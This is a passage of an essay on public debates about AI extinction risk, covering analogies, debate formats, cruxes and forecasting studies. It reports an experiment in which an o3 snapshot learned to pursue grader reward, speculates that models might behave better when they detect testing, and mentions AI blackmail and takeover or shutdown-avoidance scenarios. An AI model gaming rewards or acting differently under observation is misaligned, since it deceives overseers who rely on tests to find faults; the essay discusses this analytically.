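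These results support the general worry that training for one goal can produce a system that pursues another. They also weaken the case for Pope's advice, because a model that optimizes only for its score may do nothing wrong during training, in which case its developers have no bad actions to leave unrewarded.

But the results don't fit the evolution analogy well. People ended up indifferent to their number of descendants, which natural selection favoured, and acquired tastes that would have been hard to foresee. The later o3 snapshot moved towards pursuing reward itself, as if humans had evolved to be obsessed with their number of descendants. That fault is predictable, so researchers can look for it. The result also counts against the comparison with dogs, which *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* used to argue that models learn habits suited to their training and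 don't pursue reward as such.

The snapshots lacked the safety training given to the public version of o3, and a goal of pleasing a grader is very different from a goal of killing people. Still, the experiment provides some evidence about how likely unwanted goals are in systems like those that companies build.

### Stockfish and Kasparov

On Bankless, Yudkowsky followed his example of the chess program Stockfish with one about share prices. He argued that an uncle with a long story about why Microsoft shares are too cheap is almost certainly wrong, because professional traders would already have bought them. He admitted exceptions, such as the market's swings early in the Covid pandemic.

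The chess engine Stockfish is a good illustration. Most people know how it feels to lose to a computer, so listeners can see why Yudkowsky might predict a defeat without knowing the moves, a point he later argued with Wolfram. But he also used Stockfish as evidence when he told the hosts that anyone who imagines everybody still alive is imagining that Stockfish made a stupid move. This is true only if our survival would be a loss for the AI, which is what he had to prove.

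Chess also starts with equal armies, whereas humanity would start with all the factories, power stations and soldiers. A good player who starts with an extra queen can beat Stockfish. A doom proponent can reply that an AI would quietly gather resources before anyone noticed a contest had begun. That may be right, but it depends on facts about robots, money and security that we can't learn from chess.

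Another chess example came from Hotz's debate with Yudkowsky. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. He won after four months. Hotz, who counted corporations and governments as superintelligences, thought the crowd would have won easily with more practice. Yudkowsky answered that no group of humans could beat Stockfish 15, however long they practised.

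Both could be right, because voting helps only when most voters are better than a coin toss. Suppose 101 people vote on two possible moves. If each has a 60 percent chance of spotting the better one, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If the better move is so subtle that each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority will be right about 2 percent of the time. Adding voters makes the first result better and the second worse.

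The game is a poor test of corporations, though, because corporations mostly divide up work instead of voting. Thousands of engineers can design an airliner that none of them could design alone. Hotz could fairly say that people already live with organisations far more capable than any individual, although those organisations consist of people, who think at human speed and can refuse to take part.

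Other debaters have used corporations for different purposes. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra used Coca-Cola to illustrate how a system made of people can pursue something other than the average of what those people want. Barnett and colleagues used Microsoft to show that an AI could be too strong to switch off easily but too weak to take over the world. They expect AIs to spend some time in that middle range, which would give people a chance to find and fix problems.

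### Suns, aliens and a mind in a box

In the debate with Hotz, Yudkowsky compared superintelligences to suns and said that no number of planets (people) and moons (helpful AIs) could beat one. The actual masses fit his analogy well, since the Sun is about 333,000 times as massive as Earth and about 745 times as massive as all the planets together.

The sun analogy illustrates what a huge gap would mean, but it gives no reason to expect one. If AIs came in every size, with only small steps between them, the helpful ones could make a difference. Hotz attacked a different assumption, that the AIs would all be on the same side. Yudkowsky's answer rests on his arguments about cooperation, not on the analogy.

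Comparisons with aliens are older and more common. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, has said that building it is "sort of like" inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves forever. The comparison helps people imagine a mind that is intelligent but not human. But it also brings in assumptions about motives. As *The Selfish Machine* explains, real aliens would almost certainly be products of natural selection, which is ruthlessly competitive, so they might well be selfish and hungry for power. Optimists reply that an AI has no such history. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks the phrase "alien intelligence" can mislead even scientists.

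Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail and antisemitic outbursts by AI models as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that these vices are recognisably human, and that they are rare. This is a good objection to calling the drives "alien", but it is less reassuring about the danger, because humans with great power have done terrible things and a superintelligence with ordinary human faults could be extremely dangerous.

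Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine being a fast mind in a box with access to the slow aliens' internet. If Fridman thought a thousand times faster than the aliens, a ten-second reply would seem to him to take nearly three hours, and he would have 19 years to plan during a week of their meetings. One listener wondered why a program with no lifespan would be impatient, but the extra time would be useful even to a patient program.

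Another listener thought that putting aliens outside the box built the conclusion into the thought experiment. He proposed filling the box with sped-up copies of John von Neumann and surrounding it with ordinary people. The copies might object to factory farming and much else, but he doubted they would kill everyone. He expected an AI that learned from human writing to resemble the copies.

Yudkowsky had anticipated this and told Fridman that a person could learn to predict aliens without becoming one. The listener doubted that the method of learning mattered, since different mathematical methods for finding the highest point of a curve tend to find the same one. Somebody pointed out that these methods usually find a nearby peak, which depends on where they start. Two systems could therefore predict human writing equally well and be very different inside. A model trained on human text might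 not be like a human, but the thought experiment doesn't show how likely that is.

### The lottery ticket

In his 2026 debate with the anonymous challenger, Yudkowsky faced the objection that nobody can predict the future, so he had no right to be so confident. He replied that nobody knows which lottery numbers will come up either, but this doesn't give a ticket an even chance of winning. A lottery that draws 6 numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible results. The less anyone knows about the draw, the more confident they should be that a particular ticket will lose.

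This refutes the idea that uncertainty always means 50-50. It also explains how Yudkowsky and Soares can call the details unpredictable and still say there is "one easy call" to make about superhuman AI, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) puts it. In their view, an AI could have any of countless goals, very few of which leave room for people.

The calculation works for a lottery because the machine mixes identical balls, which makes every result equally likely. An AI's goals have no such machine behind them. Suppose that there are 1,000 possible goals and that people survive under 10 of them. The chance of survival then depends entirely on how those goals are weighted:

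| Assumption | Chance that people survive |
|---|---|
| Survival and extinction are equally likely | 50% |
| All 1,000 goals are equally likely | 1% |
| Training makes each safe goal 100 times as likely as each of the others | 50% |
| Training makes each safe goal 1,000 times as likely as each of the others | 91% |
| Training makes each safe goal 100 times less likely than each of the others | 0.01% |

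The number of goals is the same in every row, so the answer changes because the effect of training changes. Neither a lottery analogy nor general uncertainty about the future is evidence of what that effect is.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares this kind of reasoning to a popular creationist argument. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences for a protein of 100 amino acids, each of which can be one of 20 kinds. Very few of these sequences are useful, so creationists conclude that nature could never have found one by chance. But natural selection builds on small improvements instead of picking sequences at random. Yudkowsky's comparisons of AI training to natural selection and to a lottery therefore fit together badly.

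A proponent can reply that training favours only the goals that score well, but if many goals score equally well and most are dangerous, the problem remains within that smaller set. The experiment with o3 shows this is a real concern, since the goal of pleasing the grader scored well. But this reply depends on what training rewards, so the size of the original list no longer matters.

Barnett and colleagues mock the counting argument with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. They write that most conceivable motives for sharing cookies are not generous, and that one is to poison everybody. Nobody refuses the cookies for that reason, because people know a lot about coworkers. We know much less about AI, but a careful estimate would use what we do know. A commenter under *i believe some ai doomers are overconfident* recommended reasoning normally and giving a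 very wide range, instead of settling on 50 percent because a thing either happens or doesn't.

### Choosing the frightening animal

In 2024, before he wrote about cookies, Matthew Barnett collected ten analogies for AI, including nuclear weapons, an engineered virus, an octopus and something that comes through a magic portal. He objected that people choose analogies for the feeling they produce. Cotra, for example, had compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but tear off your face as an adult, and Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever.

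He agreed that the chimpanzee example shows a good upbringing can fail. To show that it is likely to fail, he wrote, someone would have to gather all the relevant cases, including counterexamples, and count how often things went wrong. For animals, the list would include both chimpanzees and retrievers. We would then have to ask which of them an AI resembles, which depends on how deeply training changes the AI.

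Some readers thought what Barnett asked for was impossible. He expected AIs to be born into human society, work beside people and befriend hundreds of millions of them, and he described this as a simple extrapolation of existing trends. One commenter called this "reasoning by analogy with extra steps", because deciding which trends will continue also requires a judgement about what AI is like. Another said most people need something concrete, and suggested that anyone who offers an analogy should also give a rival one and explain why it fits less well.

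In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas lists 55 ways of describing AI, from "brain" and "alien" to "tool" and "weapon", and traces how these affect law. In copyright cases, for example, artists' lawyers have called image generators collage tools, which suggests copying. Their opponents prefer to compare a model to an art inspector who only takes measurements. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* points out that some of the 55 contradict each other. For example, calling AI a "black box" implies that nobody can see into it, but calling it an "organism" implies that scientists can study and explain it.

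The effect of a metaphor on opinion has limits. Maas cites a 2011 study in which people read about crime described as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read about a virus were more inclined towards public-health measures, but most of them still chose law and order. He also argues that a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. This is reasonable for illustrations, but a comparison offered as evidence can be wrong, because the similarity it depends on may not exist.

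### The skeptics' analogies

People who think AI is safe also rely on comparisons. Some say it is a tool like a calculator, a toaster or Google Maps. A calculator proves that a machine can beat us at a task without wanting anything, but it doesn't prove that the same will be true of a system that plans and acts for itself. Cotra objects to the Google Maps comparison because programmers wrote that software to do a particular thing, whereas nobody writes out what a neural network will do.

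Barnett and colleagues criticise Yudkowsky and Soares for arguing through parables. Their own examples are cars, planes and electricity, which are at least real cases with a long record. They use these to argue that people make technology safe by trying it and fixing what goes wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI is different because a failure with a superintelligence would leave nobody to fix it. To people who hope that slow progress will help, they offer another parable, in which captive dragons one day nod to each other and roast their owners, whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly.

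Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. They instead compare AI to genetically enhanced humans, who would become more powerful over many generations and give everyone time to notice trouble. But nobody has raised a generation of enhanced humans either, so this analogy is also untested.

Electricity is a better test of what the skeptics need to assume, which is that mistakes with AI will be visible and that people will survive to learn from them. In 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died on the overhead wires of New York in public view, and angry residents demanded that the companies put their cables underground. The accident was horrible, but people could learn from it because it was obvious and killed only one man.

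Barnett and colleagues say that AI has followed this pattern so far, because OpenAI noticed faults in each model after release and corrected them in later versions. The o3 experiment suggests a difficulty that electricity never posed. A model that has learned what graders reward might behave better when it detects that it is being tested, and its makers could then mistake a hidden fault for a repaired one.

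## Did long debates produce more clarity than timed staged ones?

Debaters rely on analogies partly because they have to answer at once and can't send their listeners away to read a paper. Supporters of long conversations hope that, with enough time, speakers will get past such shortcuts and find out where they really disagree. If a debate does make a disagreement clearer, the recording should show at least some of these signs:

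1. Both sides accept the same crux.
2. Someone pursues an objection beyond the other side's first reply.
3. Someone says what would change their mind.
4. Someone changes their mind, at least on part of the question.

A debate can succeed without the last of these, since two people may understand each other perfectly and still disagree.

The long debates were more structured than their reputation suggests. Both of Hotz's debates had a host and a limit of about 90 minutes, and Scarfe had planned ten-minute openings for the one with Leahy. Staged debates can last just as long, and differ mainly in having a fixed motion, timed turns and often more speakers. Having four speakers instead of two cuts each person's share of 90 minutes from 45 minutes to about 22.

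### How long it took to find a crux

| Conversation | Length | When they reached the main disagreement | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira, Lumpenspace | 1 h | 8 min | Whether any level of intelligence can go with any goal |
| Hotz, Yudkowsky | 90 min | 84 min | Whether superintelligences could trust one another |
| Patel, Yudkowsky | About 4 h | 2 h 35 min | Patel's main reasons for doubting doom |
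| Wolfram, Yudkowsky | 4 h 19 min | Fourth hour | Whether systems that steer towards goals are deadly |

The shortest of these conversations reached its core disagreement first. Shapira debated Lumpenspace, a pseudonymous accelerationist, in May 2026, and the Doom Debates chapter list shows them discussing their "core disagreement" within nine minutes. They spent another eight minutes near the end on their cruxes. Shapira was looking for cruxes from the start, which probably mattered more than the length. But resolving them might not have led the two to agree, because Lumpenspace puts the chance that superintelligence will supersede humanity at 30 percent and is content with that.

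Patel also came to his interview with objections, but he took more than two and a half hours to reach the ones he cared about most. In his notes to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he tells listeners who want the crux to skip to that point. Most staged debates would have ended by then, so the length helped, although Patel could have begun with those objections.

About 84 minutes into his debate with Yudkowsky, Hotz announced that they had found the crux, which was whether superintelligences would fight one another forever. Only Hotz's optimism depended on the answer. If Yudkowsky came to believe they would, he would still expect people to die in the war. The question was therefore not a "double crux", the term rationalists (the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing) use for a claim that would change both people's minds.

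The next day geohot was glad to have reached "an empirical point of disagreement". But in the same post he suggested a different crux, whether AIs will look more like formal systems or like inscrutable weight matrices, and admitted that he was "spitballing". The two ideas are connected, because an AI could check a formal system's promises more easily. Still, the debate can't have made the crux very clear if he was guessing at it a day later.

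It is also hard to see what observation could settle Hotz's empirical question before superintelligences exist, though people can test a modest version with ordinary programs. In a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament for programs that could read each other's code, some programmers tried to enter programs like FairBot, but a program that chose at random apparently won.

Yudkowsky came closer to a shared crux in a four-hour conversation that he and Mark Miller, a senior fellow at the Foresight Institute, organised around their cruxes. The Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* summarises the two as having similar long-term goals but opposite strategies. Miller thinks the treaty Yudkowsky wants would make a singleton, a single AI with power over the whole world, more likely, and he considers that the greatest danger. Miller would lose his main reason for opposing the treaty if he became convinced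 that it would not have this effect, while Yudkowsky would have a strong reason to reconsider if he became convinced that it would.

### Did anyone get past the first reply?

Zvi Mowshowitz took timestamped notes on the debate between Hotz and Yudkowsky. He thought the first half went quite well and the second half got steadily worse. He wrote that such discussions often wander through 10 to 20 metaphors and talking points and repeat the same moves with variations. Yudkowsky would give a standard response and try to refute Hotz's particular version of the objection, and then Hotz would change the subject. Mowshowitz thought most of the responses held up, but he found a few not fully convincing and wished Hotz had gone deeper on those.

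It made sense for Hotz to change subjects often, since he thought he needed to refute only one step in the argument for doom and trying many could reveal the weakest. But listeners can't tell which steps he had examined and accepted and which he had simply dropped. Returning to a subject didn't necessarily help. According to Mowshowitz's notes, timing came up after 6, 11, 14, 40 and 43 minutes, and the two men made little progress on it.

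Hotz debated Leahy twelve days before he debated Yudkowsky, and the two debates were the same length. Leahy and Hotz discussed whether powerful optimisers seek power for several replies, until Hotz withdrew his objection and replaced it with a narrower one. Hotz also said how large a training run would have to be before he started to worry. That debate shows three of the four signs of clarity, while the one with Yudkowsky shows hardly any. The time limit can't explain the difference, but Leahy's habit of asking one question after another about the same point might.

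Leahy then had three hours with Verdon, twice as long, and achieved less, partly because they spent the first hour on other subjects.

Wolfram's conversation with Yudkowsky is the best argument for length. Wolfram wanted to examine what words like "want" and "smart" meant before he would use them, and no staged debate would have given him the time. He eventually stopped objecting to the vocabulary and began to ask which goals would be dangerous, which was a better question than the one he started with. But this took a long time. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, the two men would have spoken nearly 39,000 words, and one blogger thought 2,000 could have covered the useful parts.

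### Miessler's five steps

Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, found the debate fun to watch but frustrating. He complained that debaters on this subject never isolate their disagreements, so that about 90 percent of the discussion is "heat instead of light". He wanted them to follow a procedure:

1. Find a disagreement.
2. State a position on it.
3. Listen to the rebuttal.
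4. Decide whether that resolves the point.
5. If it doesn't, go back to step 2. If it does, find the next disagreement.

In his view, debaters produce dozens of versions of step 2 and never reach step 4. He compared this to an old martial-arts film full of dazzling movements in which nobody hits anybody. He had trouble working out what Hotz's argument was, and thought Hotz lost the debate for that reason.

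Step 4 is the difficult part because the debaters have to agree that they have resolved something. Hotz kept saying that he and Yudkowsky had dismissed foom, and Yudkowsky kept denying it. A host could have stopped them and asked each man to state what they now agreed on, but Patel had promised to stay out of the way. Miessler's other suggestion, a public repository of points and counterpoints on GitHub, would help more, because Hotz could hardly have kept claiming an agreement if the written record showed there was none.

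No debate format ensures that the best objections come up. Miessler mostly sided with Yudkowsky, but thought skeptics were neglecting their strongest argument, which Hotz didn't raise in his 90-minute debate. Miessler argued that nobody does anything well on the first try, including a superintelligence trying to take over. He imagined someone telling an AI agent to kill a person. The agent rents a swarm of drones on a criminal market and kills an activist in London, and 37 more people die in similar attacks within two days. Police around the world hunt down the sellers, and lawmakers pass new restrictions within days. He argued that early failures like this would be highly visible and might give humanity more time.

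### What can an audience vote show?

In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a public debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the motion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell opposed it. The speakers gave timed statements and took part in a moderated discussion. Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64 percent supported it and 36 percent opposed it. LeCun and Mitchell won because the series gives victory to the side that gains votes.

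A 3-point shift is weak evidence of how many people changed their minds. If the same people voted both times, anywhere from 3 to 69 percent of them could have switched, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. The side that starts ahead also has more votes to lose. If a tenth of each camp switched for no good reason, support for the motion would lose 6.7 points and gain 3.3, falling from 67 percent to 63.6. That is almost exactly what happened, so the result doesn't show that either team argued better.

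The motion also hid disagreements that an open conversation might have brought out. LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years, though not through language models, while Mitchell, on the same side, didn't expect dangerous AI in the foreseeable future. The four speakers argued a good deal about timing and language models, but neither was part of the motion. The motion also set no threshold for how likely a disaster must be to count as a threat, so two people who both put the probability at 5 percent could vote in opposite ways.

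The organisers did at least ask their audience the same question before and after the debate, but the hosts of the long debates did not. Listeners to the debate between Hotz and Yudkowsky left thousands of opinions about who won, but nobody knows what they believed beforehand.

Staged debates may also suit a different purpose, which is changing public opinion over time. Eneasz Brodski, the podcaster who worried about spreading alarm, recalled the public debates over religion in the 2000s, in which speakers such as Christopher Hitchens repeated much the same eloquent arguments for years. Brodski described these debates as a sport for the audience and doubted that they used good techniques for changing minds. He still thought they worked, because the public gradually became much more accepting of atheism. But many other things were also changing public attitudes to religion.

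### One claim at a time

Some formats fall between a staged debate and an open conversation. Shapira, for example, has moderated debates between two guests. In one from November 2025, Tegmark argued for a ban on superintelligence and the policy analyst Dean Ball argued against it. A moderator who isn't debating can focus on keeping both speakers to the point, though Shapira has strong opinions about most of the questions he moderates.

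At the LessOnline conference on 6 June 2026, Shapira borrowed the format of Surrounded, a web series in which one person debates a circle of opponents. He defended the three claims in his short argument for doom one at a time, with 15 minutes for each. Anyone could challenge him, and when half the audience had raised their flags, the next challenger took over. He had ten exchanges, averaging about three minutes and twenty seconds each.

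The exchanges at LessOnline were sometimes too short. Ishan said he was not satisfied with Shapira's comparison between superintelligence and the first life on Earth. Shapira was mid-sentence in his reply when the audience ended the exchange by raising flags to show they had heard enough. Miessler's procedure instead continues an exchange until the speakers have resolved the point. Shapira told the challengers not to take the flags personally, since people might be raising them against his own answers.

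The rotation worked much better on Shapira's third claim, that the outcome is lethal even if people learn to align superintelligence. He argued that many owners of powerful AIs would end up in an unstable arms race. A challenger named William replied that the leading companies were perhaps a month ahead of the next group, and that if one of them built an aligned superintelligence, it would foresee the arms race and use that month to prevent it. Shapira said William was rejecting the premise that there would be many owners. Ishan then returned and rejected it too, asking how everybody could get a machine that needs an enormous datacentre.

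The next challenger, Marius, said Shapira had not answered William well. Marius argued that someone who builds a three-step case for doom has to show that there will be many owners and can't just assume it. Shapira said he had meant at least five centres of power, and possibly 5,000. Marius asked whether the leading company was more likely to pull further ahead. "That's a good question," Shapira said. "I haven't thought about it."

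Three people pursued one objection for ten minutes and found an assumption missing from Shapira's claim as stated. Their turns were as short as in many staged debates, but each challenger continued where the last had stopped. The exchange also produced a usable crux. Shapira agreed that a single aligned superintelligence with a large enough lead could keep the peace, so they were left with the question of whether the lead would be large enough, and people can at least follow how it changes.

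### The $10,000 debate

In the spring of 2026, the anonymous challenger who put up $10,000 to debate Yudkowsky described himself as the director of an AI laboratory. His Twitter name was a long string of letters and digits, which Shapira shortened to 47F. Shapira explained before the debate that Yudkowsky did not need the money but thought people should have some way to show that they really wanted to debate him. Shapira agreed to host the debate on his personal YouTube channel, and 47F promptly predicted that Shapira would refuse to publish the recording.

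There was little argument amid the shouting and swearing that *Please Be Serious* describes. One listener, commenting on a post by the blogger defenderofthebasic, said that 47F had prepared nicknames and puns but few facts, and seemed not to know Yudkowsky's published views on treaties and violence. Yudkowsky did use his comparison to a lottery ticket to answer the objection that nobody can predict the future. Otherwise, by these accounts, neither man learned much about the other's reasons.

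The same listener explained that 47F, by his own account, had arranged the debate to pay Yudkowsky, believing that the payment would let him restrict what Yudkowsky said about AI on grounds of "trade libel and commercial disparagement". Shapira discussed this legal theory on a livestream that Friday. Another commenter concluded that the event had been a public demand presented as a debate. Some thought Yudkowsky's steampunk costume showed that he wasn't taking the debate seriously either, while others thought he had correctly judged what kind of conversation it would be and had behaved far better than his opponent.

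Nobody had to defend a motion or stop when a timer ran out, so the debaters had every opportunity to explore a disagreement. The $10,000 showed that 47F badly wanted the debate, but not that he wanted to find out who was right. Yudkowsky could have learned more, for free, by asking him for a fair one-page summary of the case he planned to attack. Even so, Yudkowsky wanted a second round, according to the episode notes from Doom Debates.

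### Who changed their mind?

Shapira told Brodski and his co-host, Steven Zuber, that his guests almost never change their minds during a debate and usually don't shift their views at all. He said his greatest victory was a 5-percentage-point rise in one guest's P(doom). He was probably thinking of Liam Robins, the student whose estimate rose from 3 percent to about 6. If so, he remembered the change as larger than it was.

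Shapira attributes part of the trouble to needing the whole two hours to pin down what a guest believes. More than half of what he says restates the guest's position or asks what it implies in a hypothetical case. By the time he can explain why he disagrees, the episode is over. If he is right, two hours is too short, or the guest's position should be written down before the recording starts. Brodski suggested a simpler improvement. He was tired of hearing guests go through every stop on the Doom Train and wanted Shapira to focus on the one or two that mattered most to each guest.

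Shapira also wished that guests would openly tell him what would change their minds, instead of "ducking and weaving". When Zuber asked whether he had changed his own mind since starting the show, he named David Duvenaud's argument that people could lose their influence gradually. He had once thought that unemployment wouldn't be a problem, and now saw a slippery slope. He had also changed his views slightly after debating Quintin Pope in 2023, so he has moved at least as noticeably as most of his guests.

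Brodski did not expect anyone to change their mind in a single conversation. He had once argued for religion, and it took him months to give it up. Noah Smith's tenfold increase fits that pattern, since he came back to discuss it with Shapira only after it had happened. AI had also improved a great deal in the meantime, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to the earlier debate.

### Eighty hours instead of ninety minutes

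The best evidence on whether more time changes minds comes from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran it in April and May 2023. Eleven participants were worried about AI and eleven were skeptical. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, as long as 53 debates between Hotz and Yudkowsky, while the median worried participant spent 31 hours.

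They read background material, made forecasts, discussed them, and searched for cruxes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) reports that neither group moved much towards the other. These were their median estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
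| Skeptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The worried group's odds were about 330 times the skeptics' at the start and still about 210 times at the end.

But the project did make the disagreement clearer. The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding didn't explain their disagreement. They also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and could change their estimates. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap between the two groups. The groups were much closer on the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would severely harm humanity in that time, which included outcomes short of extinction, and the worried group gave 40 percent. Much of their dispute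 was therefore about how soon the harm would come and how complete it would be. Hotz had been right that timing divided him from the doom proponents, though Yudkowsky did not consider it a crux.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents its study as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration. An earlier, larger tournament had a similar result. Its organisers gave specialists and superforecasters incentives to share their best arguments about threats to humanity, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

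On other subjects, scientists who work with their opponents seem to do somewhat better. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of the scholars reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Few gave up their original theory, but some learned when their own intuition held and when their opponent's did. These scholars could often run an experiment together. Nobody can run one on human extinction, although tests of how AI models behave can settle some smaller questions.

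### Why the comparison is weak

This evidence cannot establish that format caused a debate's success or failure, because the debaters chose their own opponents, formats and subjects. Wolfram is an unusually patient questioner who agreed to talk for more than four hours, and 47F apparently came with a legal plan. Had they swapped formats, Wolfram would probably still have asked for definitions and 47F would probably still have shouted. There are also only a handful of long debates and one prominent staged debate on record. Finally, a crux is easier to find in a recording when the producer has marked it with a chapter title.

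An experiment could separate the effect of the format from the effect of the debaters by randomly assigning pairs of opponents to a long conversation or a staged debate. But debaters change their minds so rarely that counting those changes would be a poor measure. If 1 in 100 debaters changed their mind in staged debates and 2 in 100 did in long conversations, researchers would need about 2,300 debaters in each format to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. For comparison, Doom Debates had released 167 episodes of all kinds by June 2026.

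Understanding would be easier to measure. After each debate, researchers could ask each debater to summarize the opponent's position, and count the summary as a pass if the opponent called it fair. If half of the debaters passed after staged debates and 70 percent passed after long ones, about 90 debaters in each format would be enough to detect the difference. Researchers could also ask everyone for their P(doom) again six months later, to catch slow changes of mind like Brodski's.
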